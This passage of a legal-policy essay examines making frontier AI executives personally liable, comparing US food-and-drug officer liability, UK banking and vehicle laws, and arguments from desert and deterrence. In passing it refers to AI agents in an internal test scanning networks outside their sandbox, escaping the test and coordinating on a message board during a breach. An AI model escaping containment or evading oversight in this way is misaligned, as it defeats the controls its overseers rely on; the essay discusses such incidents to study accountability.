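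The records are less helpful in proving guilt. An executive who writes that she accepts the remaining risk, and explains why, has not deceived anybody. Her note proves that she knew about the risk, as a charge of recklessness requires, but the reasons she gives are her best defence. The Deepwater Horizon prosecutors knew whom they blamed for the pressure test but still could not prove gross negligence.

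Roles and rules can also change quickly. OpenAI was recruiting a new head of preparedness in December 2025 after turnover among its safety leaders (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). By 18 August the company was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A prosecutor would first have to establish who held which job, and which version of the rules applied, on the day of the alleged negligence.

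The bigger gap is that OpenAI's decision rules cover deployment, while the Hugging Face intrusion came from an internal test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, is more relevant to the events. Its security measures include running models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections, and it refers to an internal plan for responding to safety incidents. But its section on responsibility for managing risk names two OpenAI companies and no individual. It refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail about deployment, which would not tell them who had the authority to resume cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

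## Laws that name a responsible person in advance

A law can specify in advance who is responsible for a decision like resuming OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. It gives a particular person, or whoever holds a particular job, the duty to prevent a certain kind of harm. If the harm happens anyway, investigators start by asking what that person did to prevent it, which avoids much of the problem of many hands.

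Existing laws of this kind differ a lot in how much fault they require:

| Law | Fault required of the individual | Main defence | Maximum penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine (US food and drug law) | None, if they had the power to prevent or correct the violation | They were powerless to do so | 1 year in prison, or 3 for repeat offenders | Occasional since 1943; prison is rare |
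| Seaman's manslaughter (US) | Ordinary negligence for crew, in most courts; knowing and wilful conduct for company executives | No special defence | 10 years | Mostly against crew |
| Workplace manslaughter (Victoria, Australia) | Gross negligence that causes a death | No special defence | 25 years | Few convictions |
| Duty of responsibility (UK banks and other financial firms) | Failure to take reasonable steps | No special defence, because the regulator must prove the failure | Unlimited fine and a ban, but no prison | No cases by May 2026 |
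| Causing a bank to fail (UK, section 36) | Awareness of the risk, and conduct far below what was reasonable | No special defence | 7 years | No known prosecution |
| Online Safety Act 2023 (UK), named managers | Failure to take all reasonable steps to stop the company's information offence | They did not know the company had named them | 2 years | No known prosecution |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (UK), safety information | Consent or connivance for senior managers; no proof of fault for the person the company nominates | The nominated person took all reasonable precautions | 2 years, or 14 if someone dies or suffers serious injury | Main scheme not yet in force |

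### Guilty because of the job

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an American court can convict an officer who had the power to prevent certain violations, even if the officer did not know about them. The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases on food and drugs.

Joseph Dotterweich managed a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them. Some of its shipments were mislabelled or too weak. Nobody showed that he knew about them, but a jury convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction five to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). The majority reasoned that customers cannot check their medicine, while the people who sell it at least have a chance to.

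John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He left the matter to subordinates, and inspectors found rodents again on a second visit. A jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly. He could not rely on having delegated the work, partly because he had already learned from rodents in another warehouse that his arrangements were failing. An officer who was "powerless" to prevent or correct a violation has a defence. The officer must produce some evidence of being powerless, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

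In 2010, eggs from an Iowa company owned by Jack DeCoster and run by his son Peter caused a salmonella outbreak that may have made 56,000 people ill. Both men pleaded guilty, and the government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. The judge nevertheless sentenced each of them to three months in prison. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one, but both judges in the majority thought the men had been negligent. The DeCosters had known of earlier positive tests for salmonella in their barns. The case therefore doesn't establish that a court may imprison an officer who took every sensible precaution.

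Nobody seems to keep an official count of these prosecutions. Most of the well-known ones ended in fines or probation, including those of three executives of Purdue, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, in 2007. Four executives of Synthes, a medical device company, went to prison for five to nine months, but they had been personally involved in the company's unlawful clinical trials.

The doctrine applies only when there has been a violation, so Congress would first have to decide what AI companies must not do. A ban on releasing a model without running the required tests would be suitable, because a chief executive can find out whether the tests took place. A ban on releasing a dangerous model would be unsuitable, because no executive can make a frontier model harmless as reliably as Park could have had the warehouse cleaned and sealed.

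### Ships and workplaces

The US seaman's manslaughter statute dates from 1838, when steamboat accidents were killing many passengers. It attaches duties to jobs on a vessel, such as captain, engineer and pilot, and most courts require only ordinary negligence for a conviction. In 2003 the pilot of a Staten Island ferry lost consciousness and the boat hit a pier, killing 11 people. The pilot pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 18 months in prison. The city's director of ferries, Patrick Ryan, had not enforced a rule that two pilots must be in the wheelhouse. He also pleaded guilty and received a year and a day.

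Ryan was a public official, and the statute covers neglect by public officers. Executives of private shipping companies are guilty only if they were in charge of the vessel's operation, equipment or navigation and "knowingly and willfully" caused or allowed the misconduct. An AI law copied from this statute would punish an on-call engineer for a single careless decision at night, but not an executive who had carelessly left the engineer without support. It would be fairer to apply the lower threshold to people with more power.

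Australian workplace law comes closer to naming a responsible person in advance. In Victoria, a company officer commits workplace manslaughter if their gross negligence breaches a duty that the company owes and causes a death. Employees who are not officers cannot commit this offence. The negligence must involve a high risk of death, serious injury or serious illness, so the offence covers more dangers than English gross negligence manslaughter.

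The cases so far have come mainly from small businesses. Victoria's first conviction, in 2024, was of a stonemasonry company whose sole director had been driving a forklift when it tipped over and killed a man. The director pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and received a community sentence. In Queensland, which has a similar law, a jury convicted a business owner in 2022 after a generator fell from his forklift and killed a friend who was helping him. The owner was sentenced to five years in prison, with release after 18 months. Both men were operating the forklifts themselves, so we can learn little from these cases about how the laws would apply to an executive several levels above the accident.

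Most Australian states also give officers a duty that applies before anyone gets hurt. They must take reasonable steps to keep up to date on safety, understand the hazards of the business, and make sure the company receives information about incidents and responds in time. That duty would suit frontier developers well. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board in June. Under an Australian-style duty, a regulator could ask what those leaders had done to make sure such information reached them in a form they could understand.

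A law reform committee in Singapore considered adapting workplace safety law to AI. *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (Giannini and Kwik, 2023) explains that the duty would fall on whoever has the most "proximity" to the system, taking into account their resources and their ability to change what happens next. Before a frontier model is released, that is nearly always the developer, though a legislature would still have to choose which people within the company hold the duty.

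### Britain's rules for senior bankers

The UK's Senior Managers Regime requires financial companies to choose the responsible people themselves. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Two regulators enforce it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms behave.

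The most senior people in a firm, such as the chief executive, the head of operations and the chair of the risk committee, need a regulator's approval before they start. Each has a **statement of responsibilities** listing the duties they personally answer for. Some duties come with the job, and the firm must assign others, such as its approach to whistleblowing, to someone. A responsibilities map shows how all the roles fit together.

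Under the duty of responsibility, the regulator can act against a senior manager if it proves that:

1. the firm broke a rule;
2. the manager was responsible for that part of the business;
3. the manager did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach.

Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but it dropped this requirement in 2016 before anyone had used it.

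Breaking the duty is not a crime, but Parliament created a separate offence in section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. It applies to a senior manager who makes a decision that causes a bank to fail, or who could have tried to prevent that decision and did not. The manager must have known that the decision might cause the bank to fail, and their conduct must have fallen "far below" what could reasonably be expected.

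Section 36 is a useful model for catastrophic AI risks because it requires both awareness of the risk and gross carelessness, and applies to a named group of people. Its weakness, as with manslaughter, is the need to prove causation. The prosecution must show that one decision caused the bank to fail, but banks usually fail after many bad decisions and a change in the market. No court has had to deal with this problem, because no major British bank has failed since the offence came into force in 2016.

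### Does the banking regime work?

The most detailed evidence is the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). Early that year the PRA sent a voluntary survey to 140 banks and insurers, and 120 replied. At each firm, one set of questions went to the senior manager in charge of implementing the regime and another to the staff who ran it.

About 95% of both groups said the regime had brought real improvements in behaviour across the industry, and 83% of firms said it had not caused them trouble filling senior roles. Half the firms thought it had made the industry more risk-averse, which some attributed partly to uncertainty about how much they had to document.

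Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample covered less than 10% of some 1,500 regulated institutions, but a sample of 120 can be informative if it is well chosen. The bigger problem is that the people who answered were responsible for making the regime work, and they were answering the regulator that supervises their firms. The PRA itself advised caution for the second reason.

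An annual survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is more independent. In 2016, 58% of bank employees agreed that their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. By 2019, 66% agreed. The change is encouraging, but the survey had no comparison group of banks outside the regime, and the range of employees surveyed had widened.

The regime's effect on pay is less clear. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious incidents that led them to reduce bonuses, but the PRA found no evidence that the regime had added to the effect of earlier pay rules.

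Regulators have taken much less enforcement action than the survey results might suggest. Between March 2016 and September 2020, the FCA opened 34 investigations, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine, according to a consultancy's freedom of information request reported in MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* (2020). The PRA reported investigating 26 people since January 2016, and said the completed cases had mainly concerned rules that predated the regime.

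In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, formerly chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. The bank had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not done enough to check that the main supplier was ready. He was not accused of deceiving anyone. His case is probably British banking's closest parallel to a botched AI model release, and the regulator could identify him quickly because he was responsible for technology.

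Those cases relied on conduct rules, which apply to an individual's own behaviour. By May 2026 there had been no case under the duty of responsibility, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*. The duty may make managers careful, or regulators may find a breach too hard to prove or prefer to use the duty in private. Sam Woods, then the head of the PRA, said in 2018 that for each of its priorities the PRA would ask "which senior manager is on the hook". Around 70% of PRA supervisors said the regime had helped them hold people to account.

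The government now wants to halve the regime's administrative burden. On 22 October 2026 the regulators proposed abolishing its lower tier, the Certification Regime, under which firms must confirm each year that staff in riskier jobs are fit to do them. The regime covers about 139,000 people, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). The FCA estimates that firms spend £434.5 million a year on compliance and that the reforms would cut this by about 53%.

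A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) explains that people in some senior roles, including the chair of the risk committee and the head of internal audit, would no longer need approval in advance. They would keep the same duties. The consultation runs until 22 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), and the changes depend on a bill before Parliament. More significantly, after ten years the regulators still think a small number of senior people should answer for specific parts of a firm.

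### False and missing safety information

Two other British laws focus on what companies tell the regulator. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can demand information from an online platform and make it name a senior manager responsible for the answer. If the company then gives false information or destroys evidence, and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent this, the manager commits an offence.

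The Act also makes it a crime to disobey some of Ofcom's orders about children's safety. Ofcom must first find that the platform broke its duties and tell the company what to fix. If the company disobeys without a reasonable excuse, an officer whose neglect contributed can be guilty too. Everyone therefore knows in advance what the law requires. An AI regulator could order a company to seal a leaking test environment by a certain date. However, the company would face no criminal penalty for its first failure, which is a serious drawback if that failure could be catastrophic.

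The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the nearest existing model for frontier AI, because it applies to companies that put learning systems into dangerous situations and know far more about those systems than the government does. Giannini and Kwik describe the four years of work by the UK's Law Commissions that led to the Act. A company must obtain authorisation for a self-driving feature and is then responsible for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for driving offences while the system is in control, provided they switched it on properly.

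The company must nominate an individual to be responsible for the information it gives the government. The company commits an offence if it provides false or misleading safety information, or withholds information it should have provided. The nominated individual can also be guilty, unless they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are guilty if they consented to or connived at the deception. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the company should have foreseen a particular crash. In 2025 the government said it would bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record of how well the offence works.

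Suppose an AI law contained the same offence, and a developer had to report how often its model could break into a simulated power station. The model succeeds in 12 of 50 attempts:

- If the company reports 2 successes, the information is false.
- If it reports all 12 but leaves out a second test, in which the model had better tools and succeeded 31 times, it has probably withheld safety information.
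- If it never ran the second test, it has no result to withhold.

The last company could escape liability much as the optometrist Honey Rose did, because it never saw the result. The law could prevent this by listing the compulsory tests and requiring the company to report any it skipped. Concealing a skipped test would then be an offence.

This approach suits prosecutors, who in past corporate scandals have won prison sentences for deception much more easily than for carelessness. But a company that honestly reported an alarming result and released the model anyway would not have committed the offence. The regulator would need the power to stop such a release, or a separate law would have to make it punishable.

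### A statement of responsibilities for a frontier developer

Most frontier developers already have people doing the work that a statement of responsibilities would cover. An AI version of the banking regime would make each company name them, give them enough power, and send the regulator a copy. It might divide the main duties like this:

| Area | Holder | Personal duty | Power the holder needs |
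|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Head of evaluations | Run the required tests and report the results, including any doubts about them | Enough staff and computing time, and direct access to the board |
| Security | Chief information security officer | Isolate dangerous tests, protect weights and credentials, investigate alerts | Can disconnect any system |
| Internal deployment | Head of research | Decide which unreleased models may run inside the company, and with what tools and safeguards | Can stop any run |
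| Release | Chief executive | Decide whether to release a model, and record the reasons | Can delay or cancel any launch |

The chief executive would be responsible for anything the statements left out. Holders could delegate work but would still have to choose competent people, give them clear instructions and check the results.

Internal deployment needs the most careful wording, because most published rules concentrate on release. Its entry might read:

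"The head of research decides whether an unreleased model may run, and approves its tools, safeguards and network connections. After a serious security alert, no affected test may restart until the head of research has read the incident report and recorded why it is safe to continue. The head of research may stop any run without anyone's permission. When the head of research is unavailable, a named deputy has the same duties and powers."

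Under this rule, someone would have had to give a signed reason for resuming OpenAI's tests on 7 July, two days after responders found that an intruder had controlled the package manager. The rule's effect on the 27 June alert is less clear, because the on-call staff might not have thought it serious enough to pass on. The company would therefore need a list of events that always count as serious, such as an agent scanning a network outside its sandbox.

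### A chief executive overrules the safety lead

Suppose the head of evaluations reports that a new model can help an amateur take control of a power station. She asks for three weeks to improve the safeguards. The chief executive reads her report and releases the model that afternoon because a competitor is about to launch. A user then causes a blackout, and several hospital patients die.

The statements make it easy to say who decided. The release was the chief executive's responsibility, and she had the warning in front of her. Whether she is liable still depends on the law that applies:

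| If AI law copied | Chief executive | Head of evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| The responsible corporate officer doctrine | Guilty if the release broke a safety rule, since she could have stopped it | Probably not guilty, since she could not stop it |
| The duty of responsibility | A fine or ban if the release broke a rule and she did not take reasonable steps | No penalty, since she reported the danger clearly |
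| Section 36 | Guilty if she knew of the risk, fell far below a reasonable standard and caused the disaster | Not guilty, since she tried to prevent the decision |
| The Automated Vehicles Act | Not guilty if the company told the regulator about the result | Not guilty on the same condition |

The chief executive might have had good reasons for what she did. Perhaps two outside experts had told her that the test was unrealistic, or she had restricted the model to a few trusted customers. These reasons would count under the duty of responsibility, because the standard is what a reasonable chief executive would have done. They would help her less under the corporate officer doctrine, where good reasons for breaking a rule are not normally a defence.

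Now suppose the chief executive tells the head of evaluations to describe the result as "low risk", and the head of evaluations gives in. Both have failed in their duties. If the company sends that description to the regulator, a law like the Automated Vehicles Act could make them both liable, because the chief executive arranged the deception and the head of evaluations took part. The head of evaluations could not excuse herself by saying that she had no power over the release, because she did have power over her own report.

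The law should accept a clear written warning as proof that the head of evaluations objected, provided she also told the board if the chief executive ignored it. She should not have to resign or leak the evaluation report. The law could also require the company to tell the regulator within a day whenever a senior executive overruled a safety lead. That might prevent some bad releases, since the chief executive would know that someone outside the company would soon read her reasons for going ahead.

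### The designated defendant

A company could pay someone to take the blame. It might give a person with no real authority an impressive title and a statement of responsibilities that exposes them to liability, while the founders continue to make the decisions.

In September 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Jeffrey Dawkins, a former chief executive of Vector Wealth, £269,333 and banned him. It found that he had dishonestly taken payment to front the firm for a disqualified director, who used it to sell risky bonds. The FCA estimates that investors lost £4 million. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Regulatory Fronting, Change In Control And The SMCR* (2026), the FCA considers senior managers responsible even when somebody outside the regulatory regime is really in control, and does not excuse managers who fail to understand their own statements.

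That is reasonable for someone who accepts money to mislead a regulator, but it would be unfair to an AI safety lead who took the job in good faith and then found that nobody obeyed her. *Park*'s defence of powerlessness would protect her, but if the law covered only the people named in the statements, the founder who ignored her would also escape liability. The duty should therefore apply to anyone who makes the decision, even if the statements name someone else. British company law already treats "shadow directors", people whose instructions a company's directors usually follow, in a similar way.

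A regulator could also test whether the responsible person really has this power. An inspector could ask an AI company's head of research to stop a harmless test run on a Saturday night and see how long it takes. If the staff on duty insist on calling the chief executive first, the statement of responsibilities is wrong. French law on self-driving cars requires drivers to be ready to take back control when the car signals. Giannini and Kwik warn that badly written rules of this kind could require superhuman reactions, and they similarly recommend experiments to establish what drivers can do in practice.

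### Box-ticking

Named managers may also focus on producing evidence that they were careful. A head of security could hold weekly meetings and keep thorough minutes without finding out whether the sandboxes are secure.

There are signs of this in banking. Firms told the PRA that uncertainty about documentation had made them more risk-averse, and the regulators now think much of the certification paperwork costs more than it is worth. In about four and a half years, the PRA received only 16 notices that a firm had disciplined a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules, though there were around 7,850 senior manager roles. In the year to September 2020, it received 1,360 applications for such roles, of which firms withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected an application, but some of the withdrawals may have been rejections in effect.

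A frontier AI regime could be much smaller. With a handful of developers and four to ten named people at each, it would not need a certification system for every engineer, and the regulator could interview every named person. The regulator could judge whether they had taken reasonable steps partly by results that are hard to fake, such as whether an outside team managed to break out of a sandbox.

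Under a proposed banking reform, firms would have to keep their statements of who holds each duty up to date but would no longer send revised versions to the regulators, according to Katten. Copying this reform for AI companies would be a mistake. Jobs there change so often that investigators need to know who held each duty on a particular day, and a company with the only current version could rewrite it after an accident. Sending the regulator a dated copy would take a few minutes.

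### Punishment without knowledge

The most serious objection is that it seems unjust to convict a person who did not know about the problem and may have tried to prevent it, because a criminal conviction is a public judgment that someone did wrong. Defenders of the corporate officer doctrine reply that nobody has to run a food company, and those who choose to can insist on good information. They also point out that the penalties are usually small.

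That reply is reasonably persuasive for Park's $250 fine, and he had received a letter about the rodents, so he was hardly ignorant of them. The reply is much less persuasive for prison, and the judges who upheld the DeCosters' sentences evidently agreed, because they relied on the men's negligence. An AI executive may also be unable to learn about a danger that nobody has discovered, however good the company's reporting is.

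A duty to stay informed is fairer than guilt without fault because officers can control whether they meet it. Under the Australian rule, an officer breaks the law by failing to set up a way to receive warnings. Regulators can also penalise carelessness without treating it as a crime. The FCA recently decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of the financial firm BancTrust, £99,600 for failing to disclose foreign investigations and frozen accounts (Mondaq, *FCA Decides To Fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 For Disclosure Failings*). It considered him negligent but still fit to do his job. He has taken the case to a tribunal, so these findings are provisional.

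Frontier AI could have a similar scale of penalties. An executive who failed to take reasonable steps could be fined or banned, but the regulator would have to prove the failure. Prison would require at least gross negligence, or deliberate deception about safety. Under this scheme, a chief executive could lose her job if she never heard about a leaking sandbox because her company had no system for reporting one. To imprison her, a prosecutor would have to show that leaving the company without such a system was grossly negligent.

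## The arguments for punishment: desert and deterrence

The two main arguments for sending a grossly careless executive to prison are that she deserves it and that the threat would make her and others more careful. These arguments do not always lead to the same conclusion. An executive who has retired and will never run a company again may still deserve punishment. Jailing a careful but unlucky executive might frighten the rest of the industry into better habits, even though she does not deserve it.

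### The argument from desert

The argument from desert goes roughly like this:

1. It is a serious wrong to expose other people to grave danger without good reason, whether knowingly or through gross carelessness.
2. People who commit serious wrongs deserve public condemnation in proportion to the wrong.
3. Damages and company fines do not condemn the person responsible, but a criminal conviction does.
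4. Some decisions at frontier developers are wrongs of this kind.
5. So the people who make those decisions deserve a criminal conviction.

The claim about damages is mostly right, since the company usually pays them on the employee's behalf. But a licensing board can also condemn an engineer by name, as it does if it strikes her off for hiding a failed test. Criminal conviction is therefore necessary only for wrongs that deserve more than the loss of a career.

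It also does not follow that the state must punish everyone who deserves it. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan, two legal philosophers who base criminal law on desert, regard just punishment as one good among many. Other goods can outweigh it, as Simons explains in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, a review of their book.

The harder questions are whether carelessness is a serious wrong when the person never noticed the danger, and whether anyone at a frontier developer could know in advance what the law required.

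### Can forgetting be a crime?

Alexander and Ferzan think nobody deserves punishment for a risk they were unaware of. Their chapter *Negligence* (2009) describes the opposing view as blaming people for missing a risk they had a fair chance to notice, even though they never chose to endanger anyone.

Simons retells one of Alexander and Ferzan's examples, in which two self-absorbed parents put their small child in the bath and turn on the water. When guests arrive for an important dinner party, the parents go down to greet them, correctly believing that they have plenty of time to come back. They get caught up in making a good impression and forget the child, with tragic consequences. Alexander and Ferzan argue that the parents took no great risk in going downstairs, and that once they had forgotten the child, they could not make themselves remember.

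A similar lapse could happen at an AI company. An engineer opens a test environment to the internet for ten minutes to install an update, goes to a meeting and forgets to close it. On this view she is innocent, whatever the AI agents in the test environment do next.

The best-known reply comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. His test, which Greenberg quotes in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, is whether people had "the normal capacities, physical and mental" to obey the law and a fair opportunity to use them. Those capacities include remembering things and telling a dangerous situation from a harmless one. We would excuse someone with a failing memory, but most of us can say that an ordinary forgetful person could have thought about what he was doing. Hart saw no reason to think this less certain than the claim that a thief could have chosen not to steal.

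Hart's test explains why negligence is different from strict liability, but it may treat too many people as culpable. The legal scholar Andrew Simester objects that failing to use an ability does not always reflect badly on a person. Greenberg builds on this objection and would also require the failure to show ill will or too little concern for others. Suppose two managers overlook the same safety report. One has spent the night in hospital with her son. The other never opens safety reports because they tend to delay launches. Both were capable of reading it, but only the second manager's failure shows too little concern for the people at risk.

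*Punishing the Awkward, the Stupid, the Weak, and the Selfish* (Moore and Hurd, 2011) lists other faults that philosophers have suggested, including a defect of character and an earlier failure to correct it. Lawyers call the search for an earlier fault "tracing". Tracing might link an engineer's missed alert in June to her decision in January to turn off most of her notifications. In *Why criminal responsibility for negligence cannot be indirect* (2021), Greenberg objects that the law should judge what counts as a risk by the defendant's own evidence, and that tracing cannot explain why. The engineer, for instance, may have had no evidence of danger in January.

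The two sides are closer in practice than they look. Alexander and Ferzan accept that a person can be reckless without consciously spelling out the danger. On their view, a driver who runs a red light with a vague sense that this is dangerous is aware enough to be reckless, even if she does not picture hitting a pedestrian. Simons replies that it is then hard to acquit a driver who feels slightly uneasy as he takes his eyes off the road to change a CD. Even if he feels nothing, he could easily pay more attention.

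Frontier developers publish long documents about the dangers of their models, so Alexander and Ferzan's theory could often support convicting the developers' leaders of recklessness. Their theory is harsher than present law in one respect, because it sets no minimum level of risk. Taking a 1 in 100,000 chance of a vast catastrophe would be a crime if the reasons for taking it were clearly too weak. The dispute with Hart matters more for people like the engineer who forgot to close the connection. Hart could justify punishing her, but her lapse would rarely deserve prison unless she had ignored reminders or often made similar mistakes.

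### The same carelessness with different luck

Suppose the release managers at two companies each skip the same required test on similar models. Each model has a 1% chance of causing a death. At one company a patient dies, and a court sends the manager to prison for ten years. At the other no one is harmed, and the manager gets a bonus.

Philosophers call this moral luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains that it is troubling because it conflicts with the principle that we can judge people only for what depends on factors under their control. In its example, two drivers forget to have their brakes checked and both sets of brakes fail, but a child is in the way of only one car. If the principle is correct, the drivers are equally to blame.

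Criminal law mostly ignores this principle. In *The criminal law and the luck of the draw*, Kadish points out that careless and reckless people often escape punishment altogether if the harm they risked does not occur. He considers this rule rationally indefensible, although nearly every Western legal system has it and most people's intuitions support it.

In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, Lewis offers a defence of punishing people more severely when their actions cause harm. He discusses attempted murder, but the argument also applies to carelessness. The present system can be seen as a lottery in which someone who exposes a victim to a 1% risk of death receives a 1% risk of severe punishment, and someone who creates a 20% risk receives a 20% risk. People who behave equally badly face the same risk of punishment, so in a sense the law treats them alike. Lewis doubts that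 this is good enough. We would probably object if a judge openly drew straws to decide who went to prison.

The obvious alternative is to punish both managers the same, with or without a death. If 100 managers each took a 1% risk, we would expect one death and one ten-year sentence. Shared equally, this would be:

10 years ÷ 100 ≈ 37 days each

The total time in prison would be unchanged. An endangerment offence works on this principle, but the state would have to catch the 99 managers whose models did no harm.

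The outcome can still matter as evidence. Suppose that before a release, experts thought it equally likely that the risk of disaster was 0.1% or 10%. If a disaster then happens, the probability that the higher figure was correct rises to about 99%:

0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.001) ≈ 0.99

This evidence is more useful for AI than for shootings, where the danger is obvious beforehand. However, it shows only that the risk was high, not that the manager had any reason to think so. Jurors who have seen the victims may find it hard to separate these two questions.

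### Fair warning

Robinson argues in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* that American offences of risk-taking usually fail to give people fair warning of what they forbid. Legislatures have copied the Model Penal Code's definitions of recklessness and negligence, which help a court decide whether a person deserves blame for ignoring a risk but do not specify which risks are forbidden.

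Courts have mostly tolerated this. In *R v Misra and Srivastava* (2004), two English doctors had failed to treat a patient's serious infection after a knee operation, and he died. The doctors argued that gross negligence manslaughter was too uncertain to be a crime, since juries decided afterwards how bad the negligence had to be. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument and upheld their convictions.

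But doctors have long training and detailed guidance, so those two could hardly claim not to know how to care for a patient with an infection. A release manager might reasonably not know how many failed tests are too many. Simons notes that vague standards such as reasonableness rarely decide routine prosecutions. A burglary trial, for example, does not consider whether the burglar had a good reason to steal. In a prosecution for releasing a dangerous model, the verdict could depend entirely on whether the risk was reasonable.

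The objection is weaker if the defendant was personally warned. An executive whose security team tells her in writing that agents are escaping from a test does not need a statute to know why she should stop it. A published list of unacceptable practices would give everyone else notice. The objection still seems right for borderline decisions about new models, where uncertainty should count in the defendant's favour.

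### Competitive pressure

An executive might also say that she had no real choice, because a competitor was about to release a similar model. This could be an excuse, meaning that she did wrong but we should not blame her, or a justification, meaning that she did nothing wrong.

Competitive pressure is a weak excuse. The Model Penal Code's defence of duress requires a threat of unlawful force that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. Losing customers involves no such threat, and a chief executive who cannot compete safely can resign and remain wealthy. A junior employee threatened with dismissal has a better claim to leniency, but still cannot claim duress.

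As a justification it depends on the facts. Suppose the executive's model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the competitor's has a 3% chance. If releasing hers would stop the competitor from releasing its own, she has reduced the danger. If the competitor would go ahead anyway, and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 3% to almost 5%:

1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.94%

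She would need evidence that her release would displace the other one, and competing companies normally both release their models. Competitive pressure is also partly a reason to have the law. If every developer the law could reach faced the same penalty for skipping a test, none of them would fall behind the others by running it.

### The argument from deterrence

*No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (Tsetis, 2026), published in Fortune in October, is one of the clearest statements of the argument from deterrence. Tsetis writes that he has invested in Anthropic and xAI. He also co-founded Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements, and says his legal responsibility for their safety kept him awake at night. He argues that AI leaders can make billions from decisions that endanger everyone else, while the penalties companies pay are "just another line item".

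Set out as premises, his argument is roughly this:

1. Developers will take too many risks unless the people in charge stand to lose from a disaster.
2. Fines and damages fall on the company, which can treat them as a business cost, and its owners can lose only what they invested.
3. Executives gain personally from moving fast.
4. Shareholders cannot serve a prison sentence on an executive's behalf.
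5. Executives would respond to the threat of personal punishment by taking more care.
6. So the threat would make frontier AI safer.

Tsetis wants to punish leaders who underfund safety teams, ignore warnings, hide problems or release systems that they know pose serious risks. He does not want to punish every failure, and he does not say whether the punishment should be civil or criminal.

His view is more interesting because personal liability could slow down companies he partly owns. He also thinks that accountability would help those companies succeed by winning the public's trust, so his position is not purely a sacrifice.

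His most persuasive point is that the threat of personal punishment makes managers worry about dangers that a testing checklist leaves out. This is an advantage when nobody can list every danger of a new model. But it conflicts with fair warning, because the threat can make executives worry about dangers outside the published rules only if they can be punished for things those rules do not mention.

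Financial penalties can change how companies behave. DT Next's editorial *Product liability* points out that lawsuits have forced makers of cars, aeroplanes, tobacco and opioids to change their business practices. The payments in those cases were large enough to hurt, unlike the $1 million maximum in California's frontier AI law. Financial liability probably can deter frontier developers from causing moderate harm, provided that the sums are high enough and victims can prove their cases.

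### When the harm is bigger than the company

The case for relying on monetary sanctions fails when a company is "judgment-proof", meaning it could cause more harm than it could pay for. Shavell (2005) explains that people in this position engage in dangerous activities too often and take too little care because they don't face the full expected cost. His model is about individuals, though he expects many of its conclusions to apply to firms.

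Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm to the world is:

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

The owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Now suppose the company could buy either of two safeguards for $20 billion. The first would halve the chance of a disaster. The second would leave the chance at 1% but limit the damage to $2 trillion, perhaps by making it easier to shut down every copy of the model.

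| Safeguard | Cost | Fall in expected harm | Fall in owners' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of disaster | $20 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Limits the damage to $2 trillion | $20 billion | $80 billion | Nothing |

Both safeguards are well worth their cost to society, but not to the company's owners. The one that limits the damage does more good, but it is worth nothing to the owners because a $2 trillion disaster would bankrupt the company as surely as a $10 trillion one.

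The company would also have little reason to insure itself fully. Shavell's *The judgment proof problem* (1986) gives the example of someone who buys $100,000 of liability cover but could pay only $30,000 himself. Seven-tenths of his premium covers losses that would otherwise fall on other people. For the trillion-dollar developer, the share would be nine-tenths.

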